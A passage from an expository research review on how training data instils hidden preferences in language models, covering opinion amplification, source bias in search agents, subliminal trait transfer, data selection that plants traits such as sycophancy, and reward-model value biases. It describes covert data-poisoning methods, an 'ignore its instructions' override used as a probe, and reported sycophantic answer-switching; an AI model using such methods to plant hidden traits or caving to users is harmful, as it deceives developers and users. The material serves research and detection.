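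This also casts some doubt on whether the trained opinions spread to new questions. In the religion dataset, the evangelical answer had the higher number on 67% of the training questions. A model could learn to choose high numbers and do the same on new questions with similar scales, without learning anything about religious opinion. The developers' instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to the order of the options, so the problem is not unique to this training. Shuffling the options would have separated the two explanations, but this dataset did not shuffle them.

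### Removing a preference with more training

A developer who discovers an unwanted preference can train the model again on a different mix. To test how well this works, Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each party mix, with agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then ran each training order with each of the eleven mixes in the final stage.

A second round of SFT removed every preference. For all eleven versions, as well as Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, agreement crossed 0.5 when 40 to 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. The SFT error doesn't depend on how the model answered before, so enough training on a balanced mix can replace the old proportions.

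DPO preserved much more of each version's starting preference, which changed little after training on a balanced mix. A version trained only on Republican answers still favoured them when 60% of the DPO pairs favoured the Democratic answer, and it came near balance only at 70%. The DPO formula predicts this, because a 50/50 split in the pairs should leave the log-odds unchanged.

With GRPO, the Republican-only version remained on the Republican side at every mix, even when the reward always went to the Democratic answer. This is probably because the model almost never produced a Democratic answer. If all eight samples are Republican, they all earn zero, and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The Democratic-only version reached rough balance, but only when at least 80% of the rewards went to Republican answers.

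Training orders that combined DPO and GRPO were generally even harder to correct. With GRPO last, 4 of the 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of Qwen3 8B and 8 of OLMo 2 7B could not reach balance at any mix. With DPO last, the figures were 3, 7 and 0 respectively, so the effect of the order depends on the model.

SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified new imbalances the least but preserved old ones the most. SFT alone amplified new imbalances strongly, but its effects were easy to reverse. Developers can't use how much a method amplifies an imbalance to predict how hard the resulting preference will be to remove.

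### Similar scores, different stability

Liu and colleagues found that two models with the same agreement score can differ in how easily that score changes, depending on how they reached it. They tried to push 297 versions of each model towards the group that version agreed with less. The flip rate is the share of answers originally matching the favoured group's that switched to the other group's.

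One method added a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore its instructions and output the other group's option number. This flipped 33 to 38% of answers, depending on the model, where the first round of SFT had left no clear preference, and 6 to 17% where it had created a preference that later training preserved. Some of this gap may reflect differences in obedience rather than in strength of preference, because the added line only orders the model to print a number. Prompts that attributed the other answer to most people or to researchers flipped fewer answers but showed the same pattern.

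The result was different when the researchers changed the parameters by cancelling half of the adjustment made by the last training stage. This flipped 2 to 3% of answers when the last stage had kept the original preference, but 32 to 38% when it had neutralised or reversed it. Weakening later training can thus partly restore a preference that the training had apparently removed. Fine-tuning on just 40 examples of the other group's answers also had a larger effect on models whose preference had changed during training.

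The preferences could also pass to other models through distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, on ambiguous words, general knowledge and school mathematics. None of the datasets contained opinion questions. Students trained on the opposing teachers' answers still differed in the expected direction on the opinion questions. The differences were small, averaging 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points on the teachers' training questions, compared with 63 points between the teachers.

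Number habits may again be involved. In the ambiguous-word dataset, where the options are numbered, teachers chose "1" from 13% to 95% of the time. However, transfer also occurred with lettered options, where teachers chose each letter about equally often, and with mathematics answers written out in full.

### A seller's name as a shortcut

The opinion experiments varied the preferred answers themselves, but models can also come to favour a feature that merely accompanies preferred answers, such as length in the earlier calculation. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested this with the names of online shops. They used DPO to train three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to choose between two products, with labels based only on which better met a shopper's request. Each product also carried the name of one of two invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis.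 One of the two, the target shop, had its name on the better product in 20, 50 or 80% of the 5,000 training pairs.

The products in each test pair satisfied the request equally well. The models chose the target shop about half of the time before training and 49 to 51% of the time after the 50% mix. They chose it 70 to 75% of the time after the 80% mix and 25 to 29% of the time after the 20% mix. A preference for the shop arose from what it appeared with in the data, even though nobody had labelled one shop as better.

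The effect is far smaller than the million-to-one odds in the earlier example, where the model used only the shortcut. Here the model could also judge the products, and a model that judges them well gains little accuracy from using the shop's name. The invented shops stayed below 80%, the rate at which their names had accompanied the better product.

The same method worked on Amazon, a shop the models already knew. Before this training, they chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54–63% of equally matched pairs. Training on the 50% mix brought the share to 50–52%, the 80% mix raised it to 78–83%, and the 20% mix lowered it to 18–25%.

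Balanced DPO therefore removed the preference for Amazon, whereas it left preferences almost intact in the opinion study. The preference for Amazon started out much weaker. The tasks also differed, in that the shopping data always favored the better product. Training may have made the model weigh small differences in fit so heavily that the name seldom decided its choice, without weakening the name's effect.

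### Which sources search agents favour

Song and colleagues also looked for such preferences in twelve existing models working as search agents, which run a web search for a user and select from the results. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scientific papers. A separate model, which could not see the source of each result, judged which of the user's requirements the result met. It agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers compared only results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

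Each source then received a preference score from a Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. The score is the difference between the source's expected selection rate and that of an average source. Every agent favoured some sources and avoided others in all three fields. For the four most common sources in each field, 110 of the 144 scores differed reliably from zero. The median score was 15 percentage points above average for favoured sources and 18 below for avoided ones. The agents mostly agreed on which sources to favour and which to avoid. All twelve favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while only two favoured Target and half avoided Expedia.

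These preferences could outweigh the request. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a favoured source and the better one from an avoided source, agents picked the worse one a median of 68% of the time. With the sources reversed, they did so 2% of the time, and with two neutral sources, 19%.

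Results that meet the same requirements can still differ in other ways, such as having clearer descriptions on some sites, so Song and colleagues swapped the displayed sources while keeping the text the same. The source name alone clearly influenced choices, most strongly for products, where each agent chose an item 19 to 65 percentage points more often under a favoured name than under an avoided one. The effects were smaller for hotels (3 to 24 points) and papers (9 to 21 points), and three of the hotel results could be due to chance.

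Whether this is strictly a preference depends on what else the agent knows. If a user sets a price limit and a result shows no price, the shop's reputation for low prices is relevant evidence. Some agents gave this reason. The researchers tested this explanation on five models by adding the same acceptable price to both products. The favoured source's share fell in all five, from 88 to 59% for Tulu 3 8B but only from 96 to 94% for Qwen3.5 27B. Missing prices explain a good part of the preference in some models and very little in others, although guesses about other missing details, such as quality or delivery, may also contribute.

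Telling the models in the prompt that the source had nothing to do with the price moved the favoured source's share by about one point at most. Telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap lowered that share by 7 to 23 points. The second prompt works by adding an opposite assumption, which may be false, and its writer must already know which shop the model avoids. Hiding the web address and source names also weakened the preference, but users often need to know where a result comes from.

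Song and colleagues found that sources whose results met more of the users' requirements tended to have higher preference scores, as their shortcut explanation would predict. The training experiment proves that such a correlation in training data can create a preference, but it cannot show that the correlation existed in the data used to train GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.7 Flash. Neither finding therefore establishes how the twelve agents acquired their preferences.

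### Formal text and conflicting facts

An earlier paper, *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models learn which sources to rely on. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory sets of facts, including different birth dates, universities and employers. One set appeared in five short texts in one style, such as a newspaper report, and the other in five texts in another style, such as a novel. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the texts by next-token prediction, then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability in a short test sentence.

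Both versions occurred equally often, so a model that only copied frequencies would choose each half the time. The newspaper version won 64% of the time against novels and 61% against social media posts. Scientific reports did about as well, and neither they nor newspapers beat the other. Correctly spelled texts won 60% of the time against texts with spelling mistakes. Newspapers kept their lead even when the test sentences read like a novel, so similarity between the training and test sentences doesn't explain the result. The preference varied with the type of fact. Against novels, newspapers won 80% of the time for birth dates and 55% for employers. In the Pythia family of open models, larger models had a stronger preference.

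Li and colleagues proposed that models favour text with features that usually accompany agreement with other texts. If facts in newspapers usually match the rest of the pretraining data and facts in novels often don't, giving more weight to newspapers makes prediction easier. To test this, they needed features the model hadn't seen before, so they began some texts with the names of invented newspapers. For some of the people described in the texts, additional neutral texts supported the version given by one group of newspapers. For others, the groups gave different versions, and no other text supported any of them.

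The model showed almost no preference on the unsettled facts when the neutral texts supported both groups equally. When those texts mostly backed one group, the model favoured that group's version for the other people too. The effect also appeared when the groups differed only in whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. The researchers could also cancel or reverse preferences the model had acquired in pretraining, including the one for formal text, by changing which style agreed with the rest of the data.

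Later studies tested named sources instead of writing style. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khan and colleagues, which attached different source names to items with the same meaning and found that models favoured some names. Song and colleagues' own shopping experiment extends the explanation to post-training. Models gave more weight to an invented newspaper because other texts agreed with it, and to an invented shop because its name appeared with the better product.

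### What small, clean mixtures leave open

All three studies used a few thousand training examples, except the simplest version of the biography experiment, which used about 10,000 short texts. The trained models had at most 9 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. When they trained all the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model, amplification was stronger on average, so LoRA probably didn't cause the effect.

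Real training sets contain few opinion questions among many other tasks. Liu and colleagues diluted their opinion data with up to five general-knowledge questions per opinion example. The first addition reduced amplification slightly, but further additions brought no consistent reduction. Even at the highest ratio, opinion examples made up a sixth of the data. In a set of about a million examples, like the one for Tülu 3, their 2,500 party examples would make up 0.25%. It is unknown whether a 60/40 imbalance in so small a share would still become 72/28.

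The researchers also chose a single proportion in these experiments, so they could compare it with the result. Developers rarely know the proportion in their own data, and the traits in that data overlap. Formal texts, for example, are also better spelled and more often come from well-known publishers, so rebalancing one trait changes the others. Real datasets also don't usually repeat a question in 25 wordings with contradictory answers, as the opinion experiments did. That repetition created a majority answer for the models to amplify.

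All of the models had already been pretrained on data that these researchers did not control. This matters because the instruction-tuned models in the opinion study began with stronger leanings and responded differently to the same DPO and GRPO mixes. It also limits what the experiments can show about where a preference came from. The preference for Amazon that rebalancing removed was present before Song and colleagues began their training, so their experiment cannot identify the documents or ratings that produced it.

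## Experiments in which the data never mention the preference

In Liu and colleagues' opinion experiments, student models picked up a little of their teachers' political leanings from answers to unrelated questions. Cloud, Le and colleagues had reported a more extreme case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their main experiment, a teacher model that favoured owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. They called it subliminal learning when one model passes a trait to another through training data that do not mention the trait.

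### A preference passed on through numbers

Researchers usually create the teacher with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. For a replication in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5 7B that it loved cats and thought about them constantly. They asked it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with random three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest. The student was the same model without the instruction about cats. After SFT on the numbers, it answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

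The effect can be large. In one setup with wolves as the target, the student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after. There was no effect when dolphins were the target.

The student's preference comes from the teacher's bias, not from training on numbers in general. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) replaced some of the biased teacher's numbers with numbers the same model generated without the bias. The student's preference generally grew stronger as the share of numbers from the biased teacher increased.

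Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when they fine-tuned the teacher to have the preference instead of prompting it. But the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. Language models that inspected the numbers could not identify the teacher's favourite animal. The numbers are therefore not a code that any model can read, and a developer who searches the data for mentions of owls will find none.

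### One small training step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single small training step that helps explain why the shared starting model matters. Suppose that fine-tuning created the teacher by moving the parameters from θ₀ to θ₀ + εd, where d is a direction and ε is a small distance. For such small changes, a model's outputs change in proportion to its parameters. On any input, the teacher's output therefore differs from the starting model's by εJd, where J is a matrix that gives the sensitivity of the output to each parameter. If a student at θ₀ takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

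δ = ηε JᵀJd,

where η is proportional to the step size. The part of this movement along d is ηε|Jd|². A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student further from the teacher. It takes the student closer whenever the teacher's fine-tuning changed its output on that input at all, even if the input is only a list of numbers. A student with a different starting model has different sensitivities, J′, and the corresponding quantity is then (J′d)·(Jd), which can be positive or negative.

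Moving closer to the teacher does not guarantee that the student acquires the preference. The part of the step at right angles to d could lower the preference by more than the part along d raises it. Real training also takes thousands of steps on sampled text, not the theorem's single step on the teacher's full output. Most follow-up experiments use a prompted teacher, whose parameters are identical to the student's, so the theorem doesn't directly explain them.

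### Numbers about pictures

The theorem fits experiments with fine-tuned teachers better. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, tested four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that take images and text as input. They fine-tuned one teacher to choose the target animal from pairs of pictures, and a control teacher to choose it in exactly half of the same pairs. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in other pictures and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers kept only pictures for which both teachers had counted correctly, and trained a separate student on each teacher's numbers for the same 8,000 pictures.

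The students then chose among pictures of six animals. In the strongest case, where the teachers always wrote the most probable valid number, the student of the teacher fine-tuned to prefer pandas chose the panda 40.4% of the time and the control student 30.5%, a difference of 9.9 percentage points. When the teachers sampled their numbers instead, the difference fell to 1.6 points, although fine-tuning had raised the teacher's own rate of choosing the panda by 83 points. The largest difference for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 6.0 points, for dolphins.

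Preferences for features of faces, such as beards or hats, transferred less reliably. In one model, the differences ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points, and some could be due to chance. The panda effect grew from 3.2 points with 512 examples to 9.9 with 8,000, but more data did not help in some other settings. The larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Although their choices changed, the students still recognised the animals almost perfectly when asked to find one by name.

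### Tokens and directions

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier explanations based on particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement in 2025. A language model computes a score for each possible next token from that token's own output vector. If the vectors for "owl" and some number are similar, training that makes the number more probable also makes "owl" more probable. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the preference still transferred when they trained only on unentangled tokens. They attributed the effect to divergence tokens, the tokens at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they excluded these positions from training, the preference no longer transferred.

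Entanglement may still contribute. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that it had a causal but not dominant role in number sequences. It is also hard to measure. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a link between an animal and a number can mean several things, such as similar output vectors or a tendency to become more probable together. In two Qwen models, which split numbers into several tokens, the association appeared to change sign when the analysis pooled numbers of different lengths, but not when it compared numbers of equal length.

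Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data but don't explain how a few different digits produce a liking for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues propose that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns the same shift because it makes the teacher's numbers easier to predict. When they removed this direction from a prompted teacher, its numbers transferred almost none of the preference. Adding the direction to a model without the prompt made its numbers transfer the preference. Undoing the student's learned shift removed more than half of the preference.

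This account also predicts which animal preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the strength of the preference that steering could produce in the original model correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the preference the student learned. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and the student didn't learn a preference for any of them. Different models represent concepts along different directions, so a shift that helps one model predict its own numbers may not help another model.

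### Dependence on the training setup

Subliminal learning may be less of a risk in practice than the animal experiments suggest. Most studies of open models use LoRA, whose rank determines how many parameters it adds. Nief and colleagues found that the share of answers naming wolves was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a system prompt saying it was ChatGPT named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt, but 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt.

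Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but Hu and colleagues provide evidence that this conclusion is too broad. When they trained only the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, instead of using LoRA on the other layers, the effect became stronger and appeared even in Llama 3 models that had previously shown almost none. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during both training and testing also strengthened it. The choice of which parameters to train clearly matters, but transfer does not require LoRA.

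Traits can transfer through paraphrased text as well as through numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) tested paraphrases that preserved the meaning of the original text. Two of five traits transferred strongly, two weakly and one not measurably. However, the study could not fully rule out subtle differences in meaning between the biased and neutral paraphrases.

### Log-probabilities as inner products

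Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a more general explanation that also applies to ordinary text. It relies on an approximation called log-linearity. Each system prompt s has a vector ψ(s), and each combination of a user's prompt p and a response r has a vector φ(p, r). The log-probability of the response is roughly their inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results:

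log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r).

The researchers use this to find pairs in an existing preference dataset that would teach a chosen trait. They call the method logit-linear selection. First, they write a system prompt that describes the trait, such as a love of owls. A teacher model then gives each pair the weight

w = [log P(chosen | s, p) − log P(rejected | s, p)] − [log P(chosen | p) − log P(rejected | p)].

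The weight is positive if the system prompt makes the teacher favour the chosen answer more than it would without the prompt. The researchers divide each weight by the number of tokens in the two answers, keep only the pairs with the highest positive weights, and train a student on them with DPO. The student never receives the system prompt.

Let ψ₀ be the vector that applies when there is no system prompt. Log-linearity then simplifies the weight to w ≈ u · x, where u = ψ(s) − ψ₀ is the change the system prompt makes and x = φ(p, chosen) − φ(p, rejected) is the difference between the answers. If training leaves φ unchanged, it can only move ψ₀. Every selected pair has a positive u · x, so moving ψ₀ in the direction of u, as the system prompt would, makes the chosen answer more likely in every pair.

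Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the first coordinate relate to owls and the second to formality, with ψ₀ = (0, 1) and ψ(s) = (2, 1), so that u = (2, 0). Four pairs of answers about household budgets have the following differences:

| Pair | x | Weight u · x | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 1) | 0.2 | yes |
| B | (0.1, −1) | 0.2 | yes |
| C | (−0.1, 1) | −0.2 | no |
| D | (−0.1, −1) | −0.2 | no |

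In every pair, the answers differ ten times as much in formality as in anything related to owls. But the chosen answer is the more formal one in A and the less formal one in B, so a change in formality would raise the odds of the chosen answer in one pair and lower them in the other. Moving ψ₀ to the right raises them in both. Suppose training stops when ψ₀ reaches (2, 1). The odds of the chosen answer have then risen by a factor of only exp(0.2), or 1.22, in each pair. For a question about the model's favourite animal, let the difference between "owl" and "cat" be (1.5, −3). Before training, the log-odds of "owl" were −3, or odds of about 1 to 20. They are now 2 × 1.5 − 3 = 0, or even odds.

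In real data, unrelated features cancel only approximately, so the number of pairs matters. Suppose each pair contributes 0.01 in the owl direction and randomly contributes either +1 or −1 in some other direction. With 100 pairs, the owl total is 1 and the other total is typically about 10 in magnitude. With 70,000 pairs, the owl total is 700 and the other is typically about 265.

The theorem in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* assumes that teacher and student start as the same model, that φ stays fixed, and that training can move ψ₀ anywhere and nearly minimises the DPO error. It also requires that the weights of the selected pairs lie within a factor C of one another and that no direction matters in only a few pairs. Under these conditions, the changes in log-odds that training produces on these pairs have a correlation of at least 1/(10C^1.5) with the changes the system prompt would produce.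 This guarantee is weak, only 0.035 for C = 2, but measured correlations were between 0.47 and 0.57 for ten animals when OLMo 2 1B was both teacher and student. The evidence only partly supports the approximation. The researchers compared 2,000 system prompts with 2,000 responses and found approximately the linear structure they expected, but not the accuracy for every response that the theorem requires.

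### Animals and languages from selected pairs

For the animal experiments, Aden-Ali and colleagues used Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. They removed every pair that mentioned the target animal, shortened the answers to 32 tokens and kept the top 5% of positively weighted pairs, about 70,000. They then asked the student ten general questions, on topics such as budgeting or remote work, 100 times each. OLMo 2 7B almost never mentioned the animals before training. After training, in many cases it mentioned them nearly as often as when instructed to in a system prompt. For example, one answer about personal finances compared large unexpected bills to little elephant friends in the bushes.

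The same method changed the language of the answers. The researchers removed text in a target language, such as Spanish, from the dataset and selected pairs with a system prompt that required answers only in that language. Afterwards, the student often answered English questions in the target language.

Unlike number sequences, the selected pairs also affected models from other families. OLMo 2 7B selected data that taught Qwen3 8B to answer in other languages, though students from other families sometimes began to produce repetitive text later in training. Animal preferences transferred less well between families. The target animal appeared in 29.9% of OLMo 2 1B's answers when it was trained on data it had selected itself, compared with 3.2% when Qwen3 8B had selected the data. The researchers suggest that different models represent meaningful text in similar ways but random numbers in different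 ways. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of topics.

These results show that an ordinary dataset contains subsets that can teach an unrelated trait, but not that the whole dataset would teach it. In the two-dimensional example, the differences in the four pairs average to zero, so training on all four would produce no preference for owls. In all five models Hu and colleagues tested, pairs selected to promote sycophancy or harmful behaviour strengthened that trait more than a random subset did. Without deliberate selection, a dataset would need some systematic difference between its chosen and rejected answers to have a similar effect.

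### Sycophancy from ordinary preference data

Such a difference can arise when one model writes the chosen answers and another writes the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public training data. They challenged the models' correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO.

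About half of the DPO data came from delta learning, in which a strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every chosen answer and a weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The strong model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the weak one. Training only on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference must have come from which answers were labeled as chosen.

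The DPO formula suggests that this happens because of how the labels are produced. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. DPO therefore moves the student towards whatever distinguishes the chosen model from the rejected one, including traits unrelated to the prompts. To test this, the researchers trained 15 students on data from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. However, larger teachers were often more sycophantic, so this correlation alone cannot separate the effect of sycophancy from the effects of other differences that come with size.

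The data contained no obvious examples to copy. Only 4% of the pairs involved more than one turn of conversation, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. A judge model labeled 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's view. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. The student is therefore unlikely to have learned a general rule that agreement is good.

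The signal also seems to be spread across the dataset. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by a detection method did not reduce sycophancy, and a random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Training on the 25,000 pairs that logit-linear selection ranked highest for sycophancy raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points compared with a random subset under one training setup, and did not raise it under OLMo's own. Selection made a difference on Tulu 2.5, where the chosen answers don't all come from one model. It probably helps most when the pairs' effects on the trait would otherwise cancel out, and least when nearly every pair already pushes in the same direction.

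OLMo 3 is better evidence about ordinary training than the animal experiments, because its developers weren't trying to transmit sycophancy. But the effect depends on how developers build the pairs. A judge model chose the other half of OLMo's pairs from the answers of 23 models, and training on these alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy. The official version of Tülu 3 8B, whose pairs also came from many models, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When the researchers rebuilt its data with the same strong and weak Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. All the students had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the only test was whether they abandoned correct answers to factual questions. It is an open question whether the same mechanism explains other preferences, such as brand choices that shift without brand data.

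### Recovering the hidden prompt

If reading the data can't reveal a trait, a developer can look for a system prompt that makes the data easier to predict. Hu and colleagues consider answers written by a teacher with system prompt s*. The average error in predicting those answers under any prompt s is a constant plus the KL divergence between the answers under s* and under s. The divergence is zero when s = s*, so the original prompt gives the lowest possible error.

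Finding that prompt is difficult because there are so many possible texts. The researchers' method, SALVE, replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trains them so that the model predicts the data, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text. The model often fails at this unusual request, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence. In each round, it generates 16 continuations for each of four drafts, measures how well each of the 64 candidates predicts 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

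Of the 20 prompts recovered from number sequences, 18 named the animal that the teacher favoured, which was a cat, dog, eagle or owl. When the researchers gave these prompts to the original model, it named the target animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the teacher's actual prompt and 5% under the default one. LARGO, an earlier method that also asks the model to put trained vectors into words, succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts. Seven other methods never named the animal. Generating many complete prompts and keeping the best one also succeeded 18 times, so the step-by-step search was not essential here.

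SALVE also identified the animal from data that had failed to change a Llama 3 student, so the data contained the information and the failures came from the student's training. When the researchers mixed biased numbers with unrelated ones, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same proportion of biased numbers that made the student begin to favour it.

The search was much less reliable when the researchers had steered the teacher's activations instead of prompting it. In about a third of those runs, the search generated a prompt that named the animal but discarded it because another prompt fitted the data better. A short text may not be able to describe every effect of a change in activations.

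Results on preference data were mixed. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times on each set of pairs selected for sycophancy or harmful behaviour. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training would change behaviour, and a judge model checked whether any guess was right. For almost every student model, at least one of the three prompts scored highly, but individual prompts varied greatly. One for sycophancy began with a promise to give only compliments and then changed the subject to carbohydrates, while another was just a friend's film recommendation.

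On random subsets of the same data, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts, which suggests that it rarely raises false alarms. But researchers had deliberately put the traits it detected into the data, so these tests don't show whether it would have found the sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data, where no system prompt had introduced it.

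## Reward models built on different base models

A reward model's scores depend partly on preference data and partly on the language model that developers build it from. They sometimes start with a base model, but more often with one already tuned to follow instructions. Anything in the starting model that training on preference data doesn't change can still affect the scores.

### Scoring every one-word answer

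In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary was about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. This method, which they call exhaustive token search, identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty, whereas the results from scoring a sample of answers would depend on the sample.

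The ten reward models in the study ranked highly on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Two came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave very high scores to variants of "love", as well as "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

The lowest scores also differed, going mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based model. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appear unusually often in the rejected answers of preference datasets, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. This would be the same kind of shortcut as the shop names in Song and colleagues' experiment.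 On a website where volunteers compare topics from Wikipedia, "Black people" ranked about 203rd out of more than 7,000, while its average rank across the ten reward models was 6,591. The volunteers don't represent the public, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to that alone.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues also examined which reward models had similar rankings. Reward models built on the same base model tended to agree more, but so did those from the same developer, of similar size or with similar positions on RewardBench. When the researchers analysed all four factors together, RewardBench position explained most of the agreement, and the base model's separate contribution was small and statistically uncertain. Ten existing models are too few to separate these factors, which is a good reason to train new ones under controlled conditions.

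### Higher scores for frequent words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that reward models tended to give higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". The pattern resembles what psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, in which people tend to like something more after encountering it more often.

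Positive words are more common than negative ones, so a model that only recognised good answers to "What is the best thing?" would also appear to favour frequent words. When the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the relationship with word frequency remained significant in only two of the ten models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Sentiment therefore explains much of the effect for the positive questions, and the evidence that frequency matters by itself comes mainly from the "worst" question.

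They suggest that the effect comes from the underlying model, which learned in pretraining to give frequent words a higher probability. Two other explanations remain possible. If raters favour familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, the reward model could learn to do the same from the preference data. Frequent words may also be better answers. For example, "war" is a more sensible reply to a question about the worst thing in the world than a rare word with an equally negative meaning.

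### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between love and freedom in the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They used a dictionary that psychologists had developed for two broad kinds of human concern, agency and communion. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals and includes words such as "success", "skills" and "capability". Communion covers relationships with other people and includes "love", "friends" and "family".

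The researchers used 54 wordings of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. A model that values freedom should score the word "freedom" highly as the best thing and poorly as the worst. Asking for both matters because a reward model may score a word highly whatever the question is. In the 2025 study, "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own, scored well as both the best and the worst thing.

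For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For negative prompts, both differences reversed. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 puts the higher average above about 66% of the other group.

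Llama-based models favour agency over communion only relative to Gemma-based models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

A second dictionary, which covers moral concerns, gave less consistent results. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a tendency to score these words highly regardless of the prompt.

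### The same split before reward training

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should also appear in the language models they were built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. For the best thing, the instruction-tuned Llama model gave relatively higher probability to agency words, and the instruction-tuned Gemma model gave relatively higher probability to communion words. The pattern again reversed for the worst thing. The pretrained versions, which had no instruction tuning, showed the same split. This is the strongest evidence that the difference began in pretraining.

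The researchers also compared the two language models across the whole vocabulary by treating the difference between them as a reward. Reversing the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty gives the reward that would turn any model π₁ into another model π₂:

r(y) = β log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) + a constant.

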